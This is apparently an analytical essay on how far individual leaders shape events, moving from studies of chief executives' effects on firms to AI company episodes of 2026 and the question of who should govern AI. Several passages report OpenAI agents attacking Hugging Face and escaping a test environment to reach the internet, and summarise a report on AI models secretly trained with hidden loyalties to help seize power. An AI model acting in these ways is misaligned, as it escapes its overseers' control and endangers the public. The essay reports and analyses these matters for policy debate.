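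Managers took habits with them when they changed companies. Bertrand and Schoar first explained each company's decisions by its usual behaviour, its circumstances and the year. Adding the identity of the managers raised the share of variation they could explain by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. Companies in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. When managers were ranked by their effect on this number, the one at the 25th percentile lowered it by 0.49 and the one at the 75th raised it by 0.44. In the same ranking for return on assets, a measure of profitability, the fall and the rise were each about three percentage points. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo used the same approach in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020) and found that managers also affect how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market.

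These changes happened after the manager arrived, not in the three years before. But companies don't hire at random, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not measuring a causal effect. A board that wants to buy competitors may look for a manager known for doing so. She would then carry out a change the board had already chosen, and if she had turned down the job, the board might have found someone similar.

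### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck?

Other researchers have tried to measure the *CEO effect*, the share of differences in company performance that depends on who is chief executive. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that much of this effect could be due to chance.

If profits were completely random and every chief executive served for five years, some would have several lucky years and others several unlucky ones. The average profit under each chief executive would then seem to explain about a fifth of the variation in profits, even though no chief executive had any influence. Fitza compared published estimates of chief executives' effect on profits with what chance would produce, and concluded that most of the effect might not be real. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that, with a different statistical model, the effect was much larger than chance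 would produce.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a method that also accounts for the tendency of good years to come in runs. They kept a company's results in their real order but shuffled the order of its chief executives many times, without changing how long each one stayed. If chief executives matter, the real order should fit the results better than most of the shuffled ones. They found little evidence that it did.

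The same test showed that national leaders did affect economic growth, more so in autocracies. American state governors affected crime and public finances but not their state's overall prosperity. Sports coaches had the largest effects. This pattern makes sense if leaders have most influence over what they control directly. A coach picks the team, and a governor can change a budget but not the national economy.

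### When the boss is ill

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, compared how 12,753 Danish companies performed when their chief executive was in hospital with how they performed under the same person in other years. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, stays of ten days or more reduced it by a full percentage point, but that group includes chief executives who were ill for much longer.

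Stress from a failing business might put a chief executive in hospital, which would reverse cause and effect. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at illnesses that stress doesn't cause, and at the deadliest diseases, for which executives wouldn't delay treatment until a quiet month. The results were similar. Another senior manager's illness had about half the effect of a chief executive's.

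But losing a chief executive for a few weeks isn't the same as having a different one. A football team would do badly without a goalkeeper even if all the available goalkeepers were equally good. The Danish study shows that it matters whether someone is doing the job, but not that it matters who, so we can't use it to judge whether a company's decisions would pass the "any president" test.

Deaths in office give better evidence of whether leaders matter, because somebody else takes over. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examined how share prices reacted when chief executives died. The reactions suggest that chief executives matter, but that many of them reduce their company's value. Share prices tended to rise, for example, when old chief executives died. The reactions also predicted how the business would perform afterwards, so investors seem to have had some idea of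 which chief executives were good.

Together, these studies are good evidence that it matters who the chief executive is, particularly for decisions such as whether to buy another company. The evidence is weaker that a different chief executive would make a company much more profitable.

### Leaders who skipped the vetting

Gautam Mukunda, who studies leadership and writes for Bloomberg, argues in his 2012 book *Indispensable* that the leaders who matter most are those who reach the top without much vetting. He calls the way organisations test and reject candidates *filtration*. A politician who spends twenty years rising through a party has to satisfy colleagues at every stage. Those who get through tend to be competent and rather alike, so it makes little difference which of them gets the job. A leader who has been vetted less may be brilliant or terrible, and is likely to do things the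 usual candidates would not have done.

Mukunda sorted American presidents by their prior experience in high office and compared the result with historians' rankings. The least vetted presidents often ranked near the top or bottom, while the thoroughly vetted ones were more often in the middle. Abraham Lincoln, whose only national office had been a single term in Congress, is his best-known example of a great but little-vetted leader.

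A leader can have long experience without having been fully vetted. Winston Churchill had been in politics for forty years when he became prime minister in May 1940, but his party's leaders had kept him out of government for most of the previous decade. The more conventional candidate, the foreign secretary Lord Halifax, wanted to explore peace terms through Italy later that month, and Churchill refused. If Halifax had become prime minister, Britain might have made a different choice under the same military pressure.

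The theory has some of the same problems as the crude comparison of growth rates. Parties and voters are more willing to take a risk on an outsider in a crisis, and historians give their highest and lowest marks to presidents who faced crises. Lincoln would probably rank lower without the Civil War. There have also been fewer than fifty presidents, and someone has to judge how well each was vetted.

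Mukunda's argument is still useful because it separates vetting, which affects who gets a job, from constraints, which affect what they can do once they have it. Thorough vetting can produce a leader who has enormous power but uses it much as the other finalists would have. Without vetting, someone with unusual plans can get the job and still be unable to carry them out. We should expect individuals to matter most when both vetting and constraints are weak.

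### Does this apply to founders of AI companies?

The evidence suggests that how much a leader can influence events depends on the constraints of the post, although the contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than Jones and Olken's figures imply. But freedom from constraint isn't enough. In the poorest countries, Jones and Olken found no clear effect of leaders, even among autocrats. They speculate that weak governments may be unable to carry out a leader's wishes.

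Founders who control most of their company's votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, face fewer internal constraints than ordinary chief executives because the board can't easily dismiss them. This weakens one of the systems view's main claims, that companies replace leaders who won't follow the incentives. These founders may also have thousands of skilled employees to carry out their decisions. Founders have had less vetting than most chief executives, because nobody promoted them to the job. Investors choose which founders to fund, but they are judging whether the company will make money, which may not reveal much about how the founder would behave in an emergency.

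The Danish study gives some direct support. The effects of a chief executive's illness were large in family firms and in firms without a board, where power is concentrated. They were also larger in fast-growing companies and in industries with highly educated workers, and both descriptions fit AI companies. *Managerial Style and Attention* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Managers have limited time and spend it in ways that magnify small differences in their expertise, which can lead to very different decisions in a complex business.

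But most of the Danish companies were small or medium-sized, and a firm with thirty employees depends on its boss in ways that Meta does not. Bertrand and Schoar's method works only for managers who move between companies. It can't separate a founder's habits from the company's if the founder has never run another one, so the leaders whose influence we would most like to measure are the hardest to study.

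A founder is also less free than an autocrat who rules without parties or a legislature, because customers, employees, competitors and the government can constrain the company. Most of those constraints concern the company's survival and how it treats other people, so a founder may be much freer to choose what to build than to break the law.

### Influence that growth and profit don't show

Growth is a demanding test of leadership because many other people affect it. Jones and Olken point out that a leader could change government policy without changing growth. For example, they found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no unusual changes in war or civil conflict. Wars are rare, so 57 deaths might be too few to detect an effect, and their later study of assassinations did find an effect on smaller conflicts.

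Profit is also a poor guide to most of what people worry about with AI. Suppose one chief executive releases a model after two weeks of safety testing and another after six. If the delay costs little and no accident happens, their companies' profits may be almost the same, so a study of profits would find no CEO effect. The decision could still matter a great deal to people outside the company if the model had a dangerous flaw.

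None of these studies measures safety, so we can't assume that leaders influence it more than they influence profit. An executive may also face strong pressure to release a model early. The best indirect evidence is that managers' identities explained a lot about acquisitions, which a few people at the top decide, and that governors affected budgets and crime but not prosperity. Delaying a release is similar to an acquisition because one person can often make the decision, but a company's safety record over ten years also depends on its engineers, its competitors and luck.

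The studies also average over many leaders and mostly ordinary years. A finding that chief executives usually have a modest effect on profits is therefore weak evidence about how much one person matters in the rare week when they have to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system. Halifax and Churchill, for example, might have had similar effects on Britain's economic growth in peacetime, even though they disagreed in 1940 about whether to explore peace talks with Germany.

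## Have individual leaders changed the course of AI?

Individual leaders have changed who builds the best AI models, when some of those models appeared and what safeguards came with them. No leader has yet stopped the whole industry or even clearly slowed it.

There are too few AI executives for the statistical methods economists use to study presidents, so we have to look at particular episodes. For each one, we can compare what happened with what we would expect if leaders were interchangeable.

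### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It set up a company in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control, and the directors' main duty was to humanity rather than investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Five days later he was back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

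Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers, had by Monday offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Investors wanted Altman back too. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

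The directors weakened their position by giving almost no examples of what Altman had done wrong. Manheim, in *How OpenAI*, also credits Altman's "clearly superior politicking".

Microsoft and OpenAI's staff insisted on Altman instead of accepting any chief executive who would keep selling ChatGPT, so his personal standing evidently mattered a lot to who ran the company.

But what happened to his replacement supports the view that systems matter more than individuals. The board appointed Emmett Shear on Sunday night. Two months earlier, he had said that if AI development was running at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. He held the job for about three days. Even if the board had kept him, most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft.

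### How OpenAI's structure changed

Anyone running OpenAI would have needed far more money than a non-profit could raise. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Some investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't convert.

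Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then had a competing AI company, sued to stop OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the company, and some former employees also opposed the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence because they supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. That October, OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors but owns about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft does.

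Manheim gives two possible explanations of OpenAI's history without choosing between them. One is that no non-profit could have held on to something so lucrative, and the other is that Altman lost the trust of the people he needed. When Manheim wrote, only two of Altman's ten co-founders were still at OpenAI.

The need for capital explains OpenAI's restructuring well, since investors got most of what they wanted despite a public fight. But it didn't determine the whole outcome, because state officials preserved the non-profit's formal control. Distrust of Altman better explains why so many of OpenAI's researchers became its competitors.

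### Did it matter that Anthropic existed?

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until he left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving. Manheim says OpenAI lost a dozen key employees in the departures, and with them its monopoly on the expertise needed to build large language models.

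Google would probably have ended that monopoly anyway. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and by 2022 it had a capable chatbot it hadn't released to the public. The AI race would still have happened without Anthropic, but perhaps no frontier company would have refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms.

Anthropic also had an early chance to start the commercial race. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared speeding up competition. OpenAI set off that competition anyway when it released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's decision to wait therefore delayed the race by a few months at most.

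Anthropic may have had more effect on its competitors' safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

The best public example of leaders changing the course of AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic began with a disagreement among colleagues, and we wouldn't expect it to have had this influence if leaders didn't matter. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies in 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all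 the credit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to compete for the lead in AI to set an example, which encourages other companies to build more powerful AI faster as well as to copy its safety work. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them isn't worth speeding up AI development. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

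### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Amodei's company, Anthropic, promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It has also said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

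This argument has some force, because competitors are only months behind. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much more capable, so it was more likely to have to keep the promise, and doing so would have required a much larger sacrifice.

Critics see this as proof that Anthropic will put its lead first. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped promise. According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the signatories can't all have wanted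 Anthropic to slow down.

In September Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting about a potential market of $30 trillion.

The systems view explains the dropped promise well. Anthropic made a weaker commitment as the stakes grew, even though it had the same chief executive and he still said he was worried about the same dangers.

The change also gave Anthropic's leaders more discretion. In 2023 a written policy was supposed to determine when the company would stop. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That decision depends on what he and his colleagues believe, so who runs the company may matter more than before.

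### Could four executives agree to stop?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks AI leaders give up on cooperation too easily. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she names Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all say AI could be extremely dangerous. She asks whether they would really be unable to work out how to check on each other, or to bring in the other people they needed, if they met and decided to pause.

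She accepted that the four would also need China's leader, but asked what the problem was and whether none of them had his phone number. She wrote, "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this", and pointed out that they are rich and powerful and that one of them has been on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy.

Grace is right that hardly anyone had tried. But of the four leaders, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have less freedom than she implies. Hassabis works for Google, so he can't stop its training programme alone. Altman and Amodei need investors who expect growth, and might lose much of their influence if they stopped providing it. Musk has more control over his company.

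The four executives also don't run all the companies that matter. If their companies paused for a year, Meta and the leading Chinese developers could catch up within months and then move ahead. The four could carry out a short pause on their own, but a long one would also need several other people, including some whose power doesn't depend on AI.

### From a letter to an agreement in principle

The July petition from AI company employees was an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose website lists 1,171 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask their employers to slow down.

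The letter had support from senior figures in the industry as well as from rank-and-file staff. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it and that he wanted government, rather than any one company, to decide the pace. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, went further in his comment on the letter, wanting companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

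On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI was helping to build its own successors and so advancing drastically faster, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that similar agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training".

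Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the CEOs of the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support that day. Grace had named all four CEOs in April.

The heads of four rival companies said publicly that they should all go more slowly, which we would not expect if competition determined everything. They had the same jobs and mostly the same incentives as in April, but the events of the summer had changed what at least one of them believed about the danger. In the race game, such a change can make a joint pause possible, although leaders give up very little by agreeing in principle.

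### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days later, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They say the coordination began to take shape with the July letter but mostly took place on 12 September.

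The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing privately to compete less. They don't mind if a company slows down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either.

A safety motive may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

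The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. A company may lawfully watch what its competitors do and decide to do the same. Four executives who publicly support an essay may not have agreed to anything specific. Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that it would help if the government mediated these discussions "or at least" enabled them.

Part of the difficulty Grace asked about is that American law deliberately makes it hard for competitors to slow down together, so an executive who is willing to cooperate also has to persuade her own lawyers.

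### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work on particular models, and OpenAI did so both before and after Amodei's call. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks from late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September, after another agent got out of its test environment. In August, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

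Anthropic delayed training a model even though it had not had an accident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as people intend.

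| When (2026) | Company | What it delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Training, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Work on Astra | Possible "critical" hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | An agent had reached the internet without permission |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, until at least January | A "higher standard of safety" |

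OpenAI paused development more to fix problems than to build fewer models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's August measures to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. By November, OpenAI had released Astra and an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a leader can choose to slow down. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security. It also stopped releasing new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

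But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released a new model in each of the previous three months. It says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60.

ABC News also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. If that rate continued for a year, a six-week stop would reduce Anthropic's progress, but it would still achieve in the remaining 46 weeks what used to take 92.

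Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. The company had been listed for only eleven days, and we can't tell from one day's trading why investors bought, but it is hard to argue that they punished him for the delay.

I have found no sign that the industry as a whole has slowed. Rojas notes that Google, whose AI chief had also backed the call, kept up frequent model updates. The systems view therefore better explains the industry's pace, but the individual view better explains Anthropic's delay, since no law or accident forced Amodei to order it.

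### Do researchers have more power than chief executives?

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that we focus too much on chief executives and too little on researchers. Someone in the field once guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but the best researchers can still earn $5 million or more a year. Companies can't easily replace them, so a credible threat to leave worries an AI company far more than it would worry most other employers.

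Altman's return is the article's clearest example of employees getting their way, but it isn't a very demanding test of their power. They used it to bring back their boss, which Microsoft and the investors also wanted.

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

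Safety researchers at OpenAI also failed to get what they wanted. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

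Leike had scarce skills, but he couldn't make OpenAI use its chips for his work. Brookings acknowledges this limit on employees' influence. Executives control the budget, an employee acting alone may not be able to stop a release, and others often replace those who resign in protest.

Employees seem to have the most power when nearly all of them threaten to leave at once and another company will hire them. If only the most worried researchers leave, the company loses the people most likely to object next time. Those who leave may also help a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. Leike joined Anthropic and signed the July letter as an employee there.

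Researchers' power may also be declining. Their threats to leave are effective because few people can do their jobs, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. An executive who can replace much of a team's work with more chips has less reason to fear that the team will resign.

### Is "the race" an excuse?

When executives say they are in a race, they usually mean that they would lose too much by slowing down. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest. Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Since nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, other cities' haste doesn't give a city a good reason to bring in the biggest one.

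She objects that people use the AI race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and assuming that their rivals would never agree to stop. Either excuse works only if going fast is each company's best choice.

There is some evidence that the executives mean what they say. Amodei and Altman have both asked for government rules that would bind their own companies, and someone who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to do that. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

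They have been slower to give details. In October, three months after its researchers had helped write the July letter, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would share concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that executives have understated how much choice they have. In February the company argued that it would be unwise to commit to pausing alone, but in November it unilaterally delayed its next model by six weeks. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because six weeks isn't an indefinite pause. But a company that can accept a six-week delay could probably have accepted two or three weeks at other times, when it was telling the public about competitive pressure. A year would be different, because competitors would very likely overtake it.

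### Can a delay matter if the destination is the same?

Even a leader who can't stop AI from becoming more powerful can affect when it does. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in two years, and a reliable defence against it six months later. A six-week delay by every leading company would close about a quarter of that gap, and a six-month delay would close all of it. The capability would still arrive, but it would do much less harm.

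A delay is useful only if people can do something with the time. Amodei says this is why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

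Leaders can also change how AI is tested and used. Sacks's reported intervention over the June executive order affected how long officials would have to test new models, and Amodei's two limits on military use affected what soldiers could do with Claude, though neither changed how capable the next models would be.

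## Who should have the last word over AI, and what could restrain them?

Elected governments have a better claim than AI companies to the last word over AI, provided the law binds them too. Companies know more about their models, which is a good reason to let them make most decisions. But that knowledge doesn't give them the right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Neither a chief executive nor a president should be able to decide that alone, because AI could help either of them gain power that nobody could take back.

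### The case for companies

Leung (2019), in the 2018 talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, argued that AI companies were better placed than governments to take the lead. She said that governments write laws as if technology stood still, and that officials without enough expertise either clamp down out of fear or act too late. AI companies, she argued, can see sooner where the technology is heading, and they operate in many countries, while a government's authority mostly stops at its border.

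Leung expected companies to behave well out of self-interest, because careless ones would face costly regulation and lose customers and employees. For example, companies that make DNA to order began checking for customers who might misuse it a couple of years before the practice became US policy.

However, knowing how dangerous something is doesn't settle who should bear the danger. An engineer may be the best judge of whether a dam has a 1% chance of failing, but the people who live below it have a better claim to say whether 1% is acceptable. The DNA example also has a weakness, because the 2010 US policy was only voluntary guidance and a customer whom one company turned away could try another that didn't check.

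Leung anticipated much of this. She said that companies can't pass laws, that outsiders often need to monitor them, and that some companies don't care about safety and can get away with it. She wanted companies to act first but remain accountable to the public, which was reasonable when governments had hardly started. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for binding rules. By then, Leung had gone to work for Britain's AI Security Institute.

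Companies can also claim to be faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, so officials can be quick when they already have the power to act. Congress's slowness is therefore a better argument for creating emergency powers in advance than for leaving emergencies to companies.

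Property rights are a good argument against confiscating AI models, since investors paid for the models expecting the companies to own and control them. But ownership has never included a right to endanger other people. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking shares in them. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both ideas, arguing that officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, so political favour would replace competition. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply generally, so his argument against government ownership leaves room for a safety law.

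Finally, a company can check a government by refusing to help it, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute. But a company could also refuse for bad reasons, for example by denying its model to a health service because a minister had criticised the company. Refusing to sell is a limited power as long as customers can go elsewhere. If one company had no close competitor, its refusal would be more like a veto over public policy.

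### The case for political leaders

Voters can remove politicians but not Altman or Amodei. People who never use AI have no influence as customers, but they can still vote, and an attack on the electricity grid would affect them as much as anyone. Governments are also responsible for defending the country and have intelligence about foreign threats that companies don't.

This accountability is weak in practice. AI is only one of dozens of issues that people consider when they vote for a president. Trump can't run for a third term, so voters can punish only his party. Officials can also hide a bad decision by keeping the evidence secret on security grounds. And a government can fail to act. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

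But weak accountability is better than none, and elections aren't its only source. Legislators can question officials, and judges can overrule them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy says the midterms showed politicians that voters are "unhappy about AI", and that the new Democratic majorities will probably regulate it more actively.

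These arguments support government as a whole much more than a president acting alone. Winning an election entitles a president to use only the powers that the law gives the office.

Elections also leave out foreigners. Patients in England could not vote for or against the US government, which had Fable 5 switched off. An American law could partly address this by requiring officials to consider essential services abroad and warn them before a withdrawal, except in an emergency, but those patients would still have no say in the decision.

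### Why neither should decide alone

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from thousands of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's jobs. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. An executive could secretly train a model to serve her and sell it to the government. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan and hack better than anyone else.

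This forecast concerns systems more capable than today's, and nobody has tried what it describes. But it shows why moving all authority from companies to a president, or back again, would be a poor solution. A president who controls every frontier model can use one to seize power, even if executives no longer easily can. Having outsiders test models for hidden loyalties would help against a dishonest executive, and a law that bars the army from using AI loyal to one person would help against a dishonest president.

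Some people want the public to take part directly in governing AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a research model on the results. Anthropic learned what the participants wanted, but they had no power over the company, which could ignore any rule it disliked.

### What do Americans want?

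Polls suggest that Americans want the government to restrain AI companies but don't trust it to do this well. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not go far enough. About 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. Pew also found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

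In spring 2025, Gallup asked people whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing those rules. They preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%.

The wording of the surveys probably matters a lot. Few people will say they want less "safety" or "data security", and Gallup didn't mention competition with China or better medicines in its question. The surveys also came before the accidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. And people who want stricter rules don't necessarily want a president, a regulator or a court to have the final decision.

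Distrust also affects which reforms are possible. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people agree AI needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This makes it risky for a government to simply adopt a company's plan, even a good one.

### Should AI systems ever have the last word?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should eventually let AI systems make the most important decisions, an idea critics call "handoverism".

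Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry consider this inevitable rather than good, and urged his listeners to reject it. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

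A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand over some authority. Amodei replied the same day. The table gives each side's stated position.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, according to unnamed sources | Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI |
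| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI should not govern people, but it should do some tasks with little supervision |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | Rejects the "silent consensus" that Ball described |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People should have "agency over the future" |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports a global pact under which humans always control AI |
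| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Agrees with Amodei's criticism of other executives' slogans |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Superintelligent AI will make people "like pet Labradors", although technology that enhances the brain might help them keep an advantage |

Mills based part of her report on Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depended. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

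In his reply, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more freedom for AI could save many lives. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought limits might be needed on AI building more powerful AI, or on automation that destroys jobs too quickly. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

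Not everyone believed Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. But Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, found in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the reply matched Amodei's other public statements.

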